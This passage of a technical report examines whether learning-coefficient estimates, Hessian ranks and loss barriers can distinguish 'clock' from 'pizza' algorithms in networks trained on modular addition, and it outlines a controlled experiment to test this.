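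These studies share a modulus, but their sampler settings differ too much for their absolute values to be comparable:

| Setting at p = 53 | Panickssery and Vaintrob, example in their code | Lakkapragada | Cullen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the table used for training | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Pull γ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sampling steps | 3,000 | 500 | 700 in each of 3 runs |

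Cullen and colleagues also set nβ to 30, although the standard value for their training set would be about 160. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.17 to contribute half its full amount to the estimate. Their estimates therefore mainly reflect the steeper directions, and a difference between mechanisms that appeared only in the shallow directions would not show up.

### How far the estimator can be trusted

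Lakkapragada also ran the estimator on models whose learning coefficient λ is known. For a network that multiplies its input by two matrices, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r units in between, the theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The estimates fit a curve of about 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is roughly 12% too low. That error is about as large as the spread Panickssery and Vaintrob found among their networks at p = 53. It would cancel in a comparison of clocks and pizzas only if it affected both types equally.

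The estimates were also too low for polynomial regression, where λ is half the number of coefficients. This may be because high powers of numbers smaller than 1 are almost zero, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and the estimator treats them as flat. The largest models also had about twice as many coefficients as data points. Lakkapragada's explanation, that restricting the inputs to an interval lets different polynomials compute the same function, cannot be right because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. In both cases the estimate depends on the model and on what the data and the sampler can resolve.

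In one of Lakkapragada's side experiments, a memorising network had a lower LLC than a generalising one, the reverse of the usual order. The task was to fit a function made of sine waves. A wide ReLU network memorised the data, while a linear model that received sine waves as its inputs found the general rule. Lakkapragada attributes the ReLU network's lower LLC to its many degenerate directions. A low LLC is therefore not a reliable sign of generalisation when the architectures differ.

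### Estimates for single inputs

A single LLC averages over the whole table, so it can hide differences between individual sums. *Interpreting Complexity* separates them by recording how much the loss on each input has risen at every step of the sampler. The average rise gives an LLC for that input, and the full record of 1,000 steps, called a trace, shows when the model's answer got worse. Inputs that depend on the same weights should have similar traces.

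They applied this to a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition and modular multiplication. The multiplication was modulo 29, while the additions involved only single-digit numbers. There were fewer additions than multiplications, so they repeated the additions in the sampling data to give the two tasks equal weight. They then used t-SNE, which places similar records close together on a flat map.

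The traces grouped mainly by task, and within each task by answer. Products involving two-digit numbers had much higher single-input LLCs than sums or single-digit products. Multiplications by zero had the lowest and formed their own groups, which may reflect a special rule for zero. Some single-digit products appeared among the sums, which the experimenters took as a hint that the two tasks share part of their computation.

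The experimenters did not check any of these interpretations against the network's weights, and an earlier test on handwritten digits gives a reason for caution. In that test, traces from an untrained network already grouped tightly by label. The experimenters attribute this to the sampler's noise raising or lowering one label's logit for all inputs at once. They think this is unlikely in the arithmetic network, but such an effect would produce grouping by answer. The objection applies less to the separation by task, because some sums and products have the same answer.

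Lowering the inverse temperature, which lets the sampler accept larger rises in loss, also changed the groups and the ranking of some inputs. None of the published groupings helps distinguish clocks from pizzas. Inputs with the same answer should resemble each other under either algorithm, but a pizza should also show differences that depend on a − b, and the experimenters did not sort the additions by a − b.

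### Clocks and pizzas: the missing comparison

In their 2023 write-up, Panickssery and Vaintrob announced another post on tools for telling pizza circuits from clock circuits, but it does not seem to have appeared. The notes to their code, *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, describe a test for this that doesn't use the LLC. It compares the frequencies present just after the embedding with those just before the output layer. If frequency k is strong after the embedding, a pizza has a strong component at 2k before the output layer, while a clock has one only at k.

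The two algorithms' formulas show why this could work. With b fixed and a varying, the clock's cos(w_k(a + b)) is a single wave of frequency k. The pizza multiplies this wave by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which also contains a wave of frequency k. Multiplying two waves of frequency k creates one of frequency 2k, here about a third as strong as the main wave. The test can still go wrong, because a clock that has learned a separate circle at frequency 2k will also have a component at that frequency.

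The repository contains a way to label networks and a way to estimate their LLC. It also has a folder of follow-up experiments that Panickssery and Vaintrob did not have time to tidy up. They have not published LLC estimates sorted by label, and apparently no other group has either.

The gap in learning-coefficient estimates between memorising and generalising networks does not show that the estimates can tell clock from pizza. An estimator could detect the large difference between storing a table and computing a sum, yet miss a much smaller one between two ways of computing it.

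The most relevant figure is the 10% spread in estimates among the generalising networks at p = 53. If those networks included both clocks and pizzas, the estimates for the two types could not have differed by much more than 10%. But Panickssery and Vaintrob did not report which types they had. Their networks also lacked attention, as did those of Lakkapragada, Bereska and colleagues, and Cullen and colleagues. The published estimates for addition alone therefore do not cover the transformers in which Zhong and colleagues found their standard clock and pizza.

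### Evidence from sorting and superposition

Work on other tasks suggests how the LLC may behave when a network reorganises itself without becoming more accurate. Two researchers trained small attention-only transformers to sort lists of ten numbers. With two attention heads, the LLC peaked and began to fall at about step 1,000, around when the heads started to specialise in different ranges of numbers. The researchers interpreted the new arrangement as a simpler solution, which would explain the lower LLC.

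Variations on the experiment weakened the connection. In a single-head transformer, where no division of labour is possible, the LLC also fell at about step 1,000. In the other networks, the size of the fall did not match the degree of specialisation. The two-head network's attention patterns sharpened into distinct regions much later in training, after the LLC had levelled off. With noise added to the training data, the heads took on opposing roles without any fall in the LLC.

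The other case concerns toy models of superposition, small networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. In some runs, the network's effective number of dimensions stays at about 1.8 for a while and then jumps to 2. Lakkapragada examined the LLC in 60 such models and found no stable relation between changes in free energy and the timing of transitions. The slope of the relation changed sign when the method for detecting a transition changed.

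A 2026 experiment tested more directly whether the LLC indicates that a circuit has formed. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed the clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run, which is some evidence that it does. But the LLC didn't respond to the earlier stage, at about step 700, when the features themselves emerged.

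The experimenter then made the features less sparse, so that the network kept only two of them and superposition was unnecessary. No jump occurred, yet the LLC drifted about three times as much as in the setting where the circuit normally forms. Ordinary changes during training can evidently move the LLC more than forming a circuit does. Attributing a falling LLC curve in a modular addition network to a clock or a pizza therefore requires a control, such as a network of the same design that never learns circles.

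## What Hessian spectra and loss barriers can tell apart

Besides the LLC, researchers describe loss landscapes by how sharply the loss bends around a trained network (the curvature) and by how far the loss rises on the way from one network to another (the barrier between them).

### Eigenvalues, trace and rank

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. If H is the Hessian at a minimum, changing the parameters by a small vector δ raises the loss by about

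½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every parameter raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace, on average. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves.

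The Hessian for Nanda and colleagues' 227,000-parameter transformer would have about 50 billion entries. Researchers avoid writing it out by using automatic differentiation to compute its products with chosen vectors. Repeated multiplication finds the largest eigenvalue, and averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v estimates the trace.

Most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network are usually close to zero. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows this for the language model GPT-2, where a few large eigenvalues stand apart from a large group near zero. It therefore bases its complexity measure on the full spectrum, not on the largest eigenvalue alone. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) tracked the smallest and largest eigenvalues in networks that grok. The smallest stayed near zero and the largest was large, except during short bursts of instability, when the smallest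 became negative. Negative eigenvalues make the trace hard to interpret because they can cancel positive ones. For example, the Hessian of x² − y² has a trace of zero although the function curves in both directions.

### Why rescaling changes the sizes but not the rank

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, that affect the output only through their product, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum and gives the same predictions. The Hessian at such a pair has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0.

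| a | b | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 100.01 | 1 |

The second network looks 50 times sharper than the first, yet the two compute the same function in the same way. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that rescaling can change measures of sharpness like this, which is why Lžičař avoids comparing eigenvalue sizes.

The rank of the Hessian depends less on the choice of coordinates than its eigenvalues do. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates with derivative matrix J turns the Hessian H at a minimum into JᵀHJ, which can change the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are zero. This formula requires the gradient to be zero, because otherwise the second derivatives of the coordinate change add another term. Weight decay leaves the cross-entropy with a nonzero gradient, so for most modular addition networks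 even the rank is only approximately independent of the coordinates.

### What the rank misses

Lžičař gives two losses that have the same Hessian at their minimum but different LLCs:

u² + s⁴ and u² + s⁶.

At their minimum, the losses u² + s⁴ and u² + s⁶ both have second derivative 2 along u and 0 along s, so both Hessians have rank 1. The u² term contributes 1/2 to the local learning coefficient (LLC), s⁴ contributes 1/4 and s⁶ contributes 1/6, so the LLCs are 3/4 and 2/3. More generally, Lžičař shows that the LLC equals half the rank plus a contribution from the part of the loss that has no quadratic terms, so half the rank is a lower bound.

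The missing part could matter for clocks and pizzas. An attention head computes its scores from a product of two matrices, the query and key matrices. If both are zero, all the scores are equal and attention is constant, as in the standard pizza network. Changing only one of them has no effect, but changing both by order δ changes the scores, and so the logits, by order δ². The divergence from the network's original predictions is then of order δ⁴. A pizza in an ordinary transformer could therefore have many directions that lead towards the clock's use of attention, none of which would add to the rank.

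### Counting the changes that a mechanism allows

Lžičař compares mechanisms that make the same predictions. For each input x, these predictions are a fixed distribution q_x over the p answers, with all probabilities positive. An implementation chart is a smooth map χ from a list of adjustable numbers u to the logits for all inputs, where χ(0) gives the fixed predictions. The chart describes which small changes the mechanism permits. For instance, a lookup table can change the logits for (2, 3) without changing those for (1, 4), but a shared rule changes both together.

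The loss of a chart is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fixed predictions and the changed ones, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two agree. Its Hessian at u = 0 has two ingredients:

- **From logits to loss.** Changing the logits for input x by a small vector v raises the divergence by ½vᵀC_x v, where C_x = diag(q_x) − q_x q_xᵀ. The quantity vᵀC_x v is the variance of the entries of v when the answer is drawn from q_x. It is zero only if v adds the same constant to every logit, which softmax ignores.
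- **From parameters to logits.** If A is the matrix of first derivatives of χ at zero, a small change u alters the logits by Au.

Together they give the Hessian

H = AᵀFA,

where F contains the matrices C_x, each weighted by the probability of its input. Statisticians know F as the Fisher information of the logits and AᵀFA as its pullback to the chart. Every logit change that affects the predictions has positive curvature under F, so the rank of H is the number of independent ways in which the chart can change the predictions.

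For a rule with exact symmetry, one can find this number by counting. Adding s to a, t to b and s + t to the answer c leaves c − a − b unchanged. These shifts sort the p³ triples (a, b, c) into p groups, called orbits, one for each value of c − a − b. A shared rule has to change all the logits in an orbit by the same amount, so it has p adjustable numbers. Adding a constant to all of them has no effect on the predictions, which leaves p − 1. Lžičař's theorem covers any finite group of symmetries:

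rank = (orbits of input–answer combinations) − (orbits of inputs).

A lookup table need not be symmetric, so every triple and every input is its own orbit. The rank is therefore p³ − p² = p²(p − 1). The ratio between the two ranks is p², or 3,481 for p = 59.

The theorem compares lookup with sharing, but the same count applies to the logit patterns of clock and pizza. An exact clock's logits depend only on c − a − b, which gives a rank of p − 1. An exact pizza's logits also depend on a − b. The shifts that preserve both quantities add s to a and b and 2s to c. They produce p² orbits of triples and p orbits of inputs, so the rank is p² − p = p(p − 1). At p = 5, the rank is 4 for the clock pattern and 20 for the pizza pattern. Unlike the gap in Lžičař's example, this gap comes from a difference in the logits themselves, so it gives no further information about the internal computation.

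### Ranks of trained networks

To test the count, Lžičař trained small networks on the full addition tables for p = 5, 7 and 11. The softened training target made the correct answer e³ (about 20) times as likely as each wrong one, which gave it a probability of 83% at p = 5. One network was ordinary, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The other had sharing built in. Its input was the value of c − a − b, so the arithmetic took place outside the network. Both reached 100% accuracy.

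| p | Ordinary network, all changes allowed | Ordinary network, shared changes only | Network with sharing built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 294 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 | 10 |

The ranks match the theory exactly and were the same for every random seed and for three numerical thresholds. But at p = 5 and p = 7, where Lžičař also measured untrained networks, random weights gave the same ranks. Even at p = 5, the ordinary network has more than 5,000 parameters, easily enough to change 100 logit differences independently. Its rank shows what its architecture allows, regardless of what it has learned. The middle column describes the same networks. Their rank there is 4, 6 or 10 only because Lžičař discarded all the changes that were not shared.

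Architecture would also affect a comparison of the designs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied. A network without attention that adds two embeddings from the same table always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same logits. Because there are only p(p + 1)/2 unordered pairs, its rank is at most (p − 1)p(p + 1)/2, which is 60 at p = 5. A network that concatenates its embeddings can reach 100, so the two designs could have different ranks before training starts.

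In larger networks, the number of parameters can limit the Hessian's rank more tightly than the task does. At p = 113, a lookup table permits about 1.43 million independent changes, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues has only 227,000 parameters. The transformer is also very confident. Its test loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the wrong answers have an average probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ each. As a result, many directions that change the logits have a curvature close to zero, and Lžičař warns that numerical ranks become unreliable in this situation. The softened target avoids this problem.

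Real networks also share their computation only approximately, and a tiny departure from symmetry can raise the rank from p − 1 to its maximum. Lžičař therefore proves that the eigenvalues after the first p − 1 must be small if changes outside the shared pattern have little effect on the logits. In one test at p = 7, a shared network with a small added disturbance had a sixth eigenvalue of 0.15 and a seventh of 0.000014. An almost exact shared rule would produce a gap like this, but the gap does not prove that a network has such a rule, because a different set of six directions could produce the same gap.

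### Recognising a known mechanism

Lžičař's other experiment used transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from written code, so their mechanisms were known. The task was to detect the letter a followed by the letter b. One version of the code checked both conditions in a single step, and the other checked them separately and combined the results. The two versions gave the same answers at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters.

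Each candidate mechanism was a pair of directions in the vector that the transformer passes between its layers, and a chart let the strength of each direction vary independently. Lžičař removed the pair that the compiler had used for an intermediate step and recorded how the logits changed. To test how well each candidate accounted for this change, Lžičař fitted the candidate's two coefficients on three quarters of the sequences and measured the error on the rest as a fraction of the change.

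The compiler's own pair had essentially no error at any of four intermediate steps. Other pairs of named directions had errors of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. The compiler's low error was partly guaranteed, because the target was produced by removing that same pair, so the failure of the other named pairs is more informative. The test distinguished the pairs by which logits they could change. Rank did not help, because the correct charts all had rank two and every other pair also had two directions.

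It stopped working under two conditions:

- At the final output step of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair.
- When Lžičař let each candidate mix its two directions freely, at least 99.8% of the random pairs tied with the correct one at three of the four intermediate steps.

The method can therefore check a proposed mechanism if the allowed changes are narrow enough and researchers already know what to propose. For a clock or a pizza, they would naturally propose changes to particular circles or attention products, which they would first have to find by reverse-engineering the network.

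### Curvature measurements on modular addition

Several studies have measured curvature in modular addition networks, mainly to test whether flat minima generalise better. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards flat regions by lowering the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters.

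The 180 runs with SAM and no weight decay ended at by far the flattest minima, as measured by the leading Hessian eigenvalue, but they all memorised the training data and none generalised. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised, although their minima were much sharper. Adding SAM to weight decay made networks generalise up to four times sooner, measured in epochs. Some of the difference in sharpness may come from confidence, since weight decay restrains the logits and cross-entropy is more curved when a network is less confident.

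Harwani also divided the largest eigenvalue by the squared length of the parameter vector. This correction removes the effect of rescaling in the two-weight example, where the ratio is 1 for both networks. It does not work in general, because one can rescale some neurons and not others. The runs with SAM alone were still the flattest after the correction.

A small construction in the same paper shows how the trace can miss a difference between mechanisms. The inputs are lists of d signs, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two signs. A memorising network has one ReLU neuron for every training example. A generalising network has one for every pattern of the first C signs, where C is at least 2. In both networks, each training example activates exactly one neuron, and the squared derivatives of the output add up to

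r² + (d + 1)/r²,

where r sets the scale of the weights. This is also the trace of the Hessian for the squared loss, so the two networks have equal traces.

Their ranks differ, however. In the memorising network, each of the n examples depends on its own neuron, so the rank is n. In the generalising network, examples with the same pattern share a neuron, which supplies at most d − C + 1 directions, so the rank is at most 2^C(d − C + 1). With d = 10, C = 2 and n = 500, the memorising network has rank 500 and the generalising network has rank at most 36. Adding neurons that are inactive on every input would not change either figure. The rank was full in Lžičař's ordinary networks regardless of training, but those networks used tanh neurons, which respond to almost every input. ReLU networks trained on modular addition may lie between these cases, and their ranks could provide some information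 about memorising even if they do not distinguish one generalising algorithm from another.

Cullen and colleagues compared the Hessian trace with the LLC during training in their 100 networks for addition modulo 53, which used a squaring activation. The trace followed the LLC's rise and fall until the networks had generalised, then began to rise while the LLC was still falling. They suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network but making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. Changes in the scale of the weights could also raise the trace without affecting the exact LLC. Either way, the two measures can move in opposite directions in networks whose accuracy no longer changes, so one cannot substitute for the other when comparing clocks with pizzas.

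Other work uses "flat" in different senses. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) tracks "relative flatness" in a network trained modulo 37. Harwani cautions that this measure can change with a network's confidence even if its answers stay the same. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), "flat" means that the training loss stays nearly level over time, not that the landscape has low curvature. In 20 networks trained modulo 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to 92–98%. Matching networks by training loss therefore does not ensure that they use the same mechanism.

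The directions with large eigenvalues may be more informative than the eigenvalues themselves. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) examined the empirical neural tangent kernel, which is closely related to the Hessian and compares how strongly different outputs depend on the same parameters. In a plain network trained on modular arithmetic, the directions ranked 57 to 112 came to match waves in the sum of the inputs. The paper also aligned a transformer's kernel with Fourier features. The plain network used every frequency, while the transformer used a few and followed the clock's formulas. This compares two algorithms, but the architectures also differ, and the paper presents neither network as a pizza. No one appears to have published the Hessian spectra of networks labelled as clocks and pizzas.

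### Low-loss paths between networks

Curvature describes the landscape only close to one network. Mode connectivity asks whether two trained networks, or modes, are joined by a path along which the loss stays low. The path may bend. If it has to be straight, the property is called linear mode connectivity, and the usual measure of failure is the loss barrier:

max over t of L((1 − t)w_A + t·w_B) − [(1 − t)L(w_A) + t·L(w_B)],

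where w_A and w_B are the parameters of the two networks and t runs from 0 to 1. The formula takes the loss of each blended network and subtracts the same blend of the two original losses. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the barrier is typically highest halfway.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reports that a search algorithm found a curved path between two networks trained independently on addition modulo 97. Along the path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. The paper conjectures that all such solutions form a single connected region.

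A curved low-loss path between a clock and a pizza would not show that the two networks share an algorithm. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) states that in a large enough network, a continuous low-loss path exists even between solutions with different mechanisms. The path would therefore be compatible with one algorithm, two separate algorithms, or a continuous range of algorithms between the clock and the pizza.

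Lubana and colleagues propose that straight paths are more informative. They conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight path between two networks after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. They tested this on image classifiers, adding a small box to some training images at a position that indicated the correct label, so a network could learn to use the box instead of the object. Simple low-loss curves connected networks trained with boxes to networks trained without them, but the straight path between them had a barrier even after their neurons were matched.

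They then took networks that relied on the boxes and trained them further on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the new network usually stayed connected to the old one by a straight path and still relied on the boxes. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network's reliance on the boxes changed. Lubana and colleagues also designed a training method to create a barrier. When 60% of the original images had boxes, networks trained this way correctly classified 73% of images with randomly placed boxes, compared with 24% after ordinary further training at a medium learning rate. The method also directly discourages the network from using the boxes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the barrier alone.

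The conjecture applies in only one direction. Lubana and colleagues accept that networks with different mechanisms can sometimes have no barrier between them, so the absence of a barrier would not prove that a clock and a pizza use the same mechanism.

Their definition of a mechanism is also a poor fit for modular addition. Two networks count as mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to the input leave their loss unaffected. An adding network needs both a and b, whereas an image network can ignore either the box or the object. Randomly changing the difference a − b while keeping the sum fixed would alter a pizza's loss on individual pairs, but would leave the average loss over the full table unchanged for both pizzas and clocks. Clocks and pizzas are therefore similar under this definition, and the conjecture would predict no barrier between them once symmetries are removed.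 Using barriers to separate the two algorithms requires a finer definition based on internal computation, which the image experiments did not test.

### Barriers without a difference in mechanism

Symmetries can produce large barriers between networks that work in exactly the same way. For example, a pair of ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 computes |x| in the pizza algorithm. If a second network differs only in the order of these two neurons, then halfway between the networks both weights are zero, and the output is zero for every x.

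To deal with this, researchers reorder the neurons of one network to match the other before measuring the barrier. *BUMP* (2026) calls such pairs "aligned" and unaligned pairs "naïve", and it cites earlier work in which alignment removed the barrier completely. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths usually appear only after alignment or between networks that shared their early training. We should therefore expect a barrier between two unaligned networks from different random seeds, whatever their algorithms.

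Rescaling creates barriers too. In the two-weight example, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, but halfway between them both weights are 5.05, their product is about 25.5, and the loss is about 300. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large in networks with ReLU-like activations and that, under further assumptions, this holds even when some neurons may be reordered. Lubana and colleagues think symmetries other than reordering are unlikely to matter for networks found by ordinary training. For rescaling, weight decay supports this view because it favours balanced weights.

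Weight decay leaves some other symmetries of a transformer in place. If the transformer has no normalisation layers, like that of Nanda and colleagues, one can rotate all the embedding vectors and compensate by rotating the matrices that read and write them, without changing the predictions or the overall size of the weights. Two clocks with identical frequencies can therefore have their circles in differently oriented planes. Averaging their weights would distort both sets of circles, and reordering the hidden neurons would not correct this.

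Two networks may still use different frequencies after perfect alignment. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network and four others trained from different seeds all used Fourier multiplication, but with different key frequencies. No reordering or rotation turns a circle of frequency 14 into one of frequency 35, so a barrier between two clocks may remain after every symmetry has been removed. Whether a difference in frequency counts as a different mechanism depends on the definition, but it confounds the comparison of clocks with pizzas. A barrier between a clock and a pizza would be evidence of different algorithms only if it clearly exceeded the barriers between clocks and between pizzas. No one seems to have published measurements of any of these barriers along straight paths for modular addition.

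## What a controlled comparison of clock and pizza would have to hold fixed

The simplest comparison would estimate the LLC of Model A, the standard pizza network, and Model B, the standard clock network. The two estimates would almost certainly differ. The networks differ in attention, loss and probably the number of active neurons, and each of these can shift the estimate even if the algorithm stays the same.

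### Attention

At attention rate 0, as Zhong and colleagues note, the query and key matrices have no effect because constant attention weights replace the ones they would produce. In their standard network, which has width 128 and four heads, the two matrices hold 32,768 parameters, about 15% of the total. Changing these parameters doesn't change the loss, so they add nothing to λ in a constant-attention pizza network.

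In an ordinary transformer, the query and key parameters can affect the output. After allowing for the symmetry between query and key, these parameters have at most 28,672 independent directions, so they could raise λ by at most 14,336. The actual increase is surely much smaller, but it needn't be zero. A constant-attention network could therefore have a lower LLC than an ordinary transformer even if both added numbers in the same way.

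The same problem occurs in milder form at intermediate attention rates. The rate α multiplies the learned attention, so a small change to the query or key weights alters the logits in proportion to α, and the resulting curvature of the loss is proportional to α². With nβ = 427 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 at α = 1 contributes 0.49 to the estimate. At α = 0.1 its curvature is 0.001 and it contributes 0.15. It would contribute 0.5 to the exact λ in both cases. Across a sweep of attention rates, the estimated LLC could therefore rise smoothly from pizzas to clocks for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

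The rate α also changes how much signal passes through the layer. Constant attention gives both positions a weight of 1, while learned weights sum to 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. A network can compensate by rescaling other matrices, which does not change the exact λ but can shift its estimate.

### Frequencies and live neurons

Networks of the same design learn different numbers of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues put the usual range at three to seven for networks with trained embeddings. Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding table learn every frequency, 29 in total for p = 59. Learning more frequencies also lowers the loss, because the probability of wrong answers falls roughly exponentially with their number. If pizzas tend to learn more frequencies than clocks to cover their weak pairs, the extra frequencies could cause a gap in LLC between the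 groups. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates hardly depended on the number of frequencies, but their networks had no attention, and nobody has checked this for transformers.

Weight decay also leaves different numbers of live neurons in networks of equal width. In Cullen and colleagues' formula for squaring networks, each live neuron adds 88 to λ at p = 59, so ten extra neurons add 880. A gap that large could easily hide a difference between algorithms or be mistaken for one. No formula is available to correct for it in a trained transformer. McCracken and colleagues say that they don't know how many neurons a frequency needs, and that finding out may take a separate paper.

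### Loss, confidence and the missing minimum

Networks with perfect accuracy can have very different losses. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network can classify every training pair correctly at any cross-entropy below log p, which is 4.08 for p = 59. Once every answer is right, doubling all the logits lowers the loss, so with ordinary labels the cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights. The LLC requires the network to be at a minimum of the cross-entropy, and weight decay does not put it there, although it does stop the logits from growing.

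A network's confidence also affects the curvature of its loss. If a network assigns a small total probability ε to the wrong answers, its loss is about ε, and the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is proportional to ε. The pizza network whose weights Zhong and colleagues analyzed had a loss of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the clock network of Nanda and colleagues had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Other things being equal, the pizza network's loss would therefore be about 2.6 times as curved.

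At such losses, neither curvature would affect the sampler much. With nβ = 427 and γ = 1, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.0023 to contribute half its full amount. The estimate would mostly reflect weight changes large enough to make some answers wrong, far from the trained network.

Softened labels like Lžičař's are one remedy, because they give the loss a minimum at finite logits. For p = 59, labels that make the right answer e³ times as likely as each wrong one give it a probability of only 26%, but a factor of e⁸ gives it 98%.

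But softened labels could change what the networks learn. At the minimum, every wrong answer has the same logit. A network needs all 29 frequencies in equal strength to produce that pattern from waves in a + b − c, and five of them account for only 17% of its variance. Training might therefore push networks towards many more circles than clocks and pizzas normally have. Every network that reached the minimum would also have identical logits, so the correct logit could no longer depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues use that dependence to recognise a pizza.

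Another remedy is to change the measurement and keep training the same. Lžičař's implementation charts measure divergence from a fixed set of predictions, and an experimenter could use each trained network's own predictions as that set. Every network would then be exactly at a minimum, with zero divergence. Dividing each network's logits by a suitable constant beforehand would give all the networks the same average cross-entropy. The result would describe how easily small changes disturb a network's answers, but it would be less informative about which solution a Bayesian learner of the task favors, which is the question λ was introduced to answer.

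### A worked example in one architecture

The following calculation is new to this report and uses the squaring network of Cullen and colleagues, which has separate input weights for a and b. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in a with phase φ_a to a wave in b with phase φ_b, then squares the total. Its output weight for answer c is cos(w_k c + φ_a + φ_b). The network has the pizza's disc if φ_a = φ_b in every neuron, and the torus if the two phases are independent.

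Averaging over evenly spread phases gives these logits for one frequency:

equal phases: cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

independent phases: ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The first is the pizza logit with its factor squared, and the second is a clock logit. Now let p = 59 and add up all 29 frequencies. The sum of cos(w_k m) over k = 1 to 29 is 29 if m is a multiple of 59 and −½ otherwise. For a ≠ b, the totals are:

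| Answer c | Equal phases | Independent phases |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 14.25 | 14.5 |
| 2a or 2b | 6.875 | −0.25 |
| Any other | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The answers 2a and 2b score well with equal phases because cos²(x/2) = ½ + ½ cos x. Multiplying out leaves the terms ¼ cos(w_k(2a − c)) and ¼ cos(w_k(2b − c)), which peak at those two answers. When a = b, all three peaks coincide, and the right answer scores 29 while every other answer scores −0.5.

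Both networks give the right answer for every pair. But Cullen and colleagues trained with a squared loss, with a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. The independent-phase network can match these targets exactly if we add 0.25 to every logit and divide by 14.75. The equal-phase network cannot, because its logits take three different values, and no shift and rescaling can turn three values into two. Even with the best possible output weights, its neurons explain only two thirds of the variance in the targets, and the input weights still have a nonzero gradient. The network is therefore not at a minimum of the squared loss, so its LLC is undefined, even though the sampler would still return a number.

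An equal-phase network can repair its logits by subtracting

½ cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which has the form of the accompanying pizza that Zhong and colleagues found in real networks. Neurons that add a constant to waves of frequency 2k before squaring can supply it, and they too treat a and b alike. The repaired network has exactly the same logits as the independent-phase one.

Nine neurons per frequency are enough for either design. The independent-phase network uses every combination of three phases for a and three for b, and the repaired network uses five main neurons and four correcting ones. Both networks have 261 neurons, the same frequencies, the same outputs and zero loss. Cullen and colleagues' formula gives λ = 22,968 for both because it depends only on p and the number of neurons. However, it assumes that the neurons are unrelated, which is not true of either network.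 Any real difference in λ would have to come from how the computation is divided among the neurons.

A fair test should use pizza networks with whatever corrections they learned in training, because training would move a network away from the bare pizza formula.

### A usable experiment

Every network should have the same architecture, attention rate and training settings, and differ only in its random seed. The attention rate should lie near the boundary between pizzas and clocks, so that different seeds produce both. One candidate is ordinary attention at width 1,024, where Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza after several tries. This avoids an artificial mixture of two kinds of attention, but a pilot would be needed to measure how often pizzas and clocks appear. If a third of the networks have circular embeddings, as in Zhong and colleagues' one-layer sweep, 300 runs would leave about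 100 networks to compare.

The comparison should label each network as a clock or a pizza before measuring any geometry, using at least two different kinds of test. Distance irrelevance is computed only from the outputs. A second test could replace each head's learned attention with its average over all pairs and count how many sums the network still gets right. Accuracy should fall only a little in a pizza but a lot in a clock. Gradient symmetricity is less suitable as the only label, because it overlaps with what the LLC responds to. The phase differences that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured would provide a further check on the network's internals.

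Some plausible labels do not work at all. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan track the share of the hidden neurons' variance that depends only on a + b. In the worked example, before the repair, this share is two fifths whether the phases are equal or independent, because the phases do not change the size of any term in the square.

Many networks near the boundary will probably be hybrids. Discarding them makes the groups more distinct but also makes the test easier, so the experimenter should also report how the LLC varies with the label scores across all the networks.

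The comparison should then pair each pizza network with a clock network that has the same number of frequencies, a similar number of live neurons and a similar loss. These quantities depend on one another, so close matches may be scarce, and the results should include the number of unmatched networks. If pizza networks almost always have more live neurons, for example, matching cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of size.

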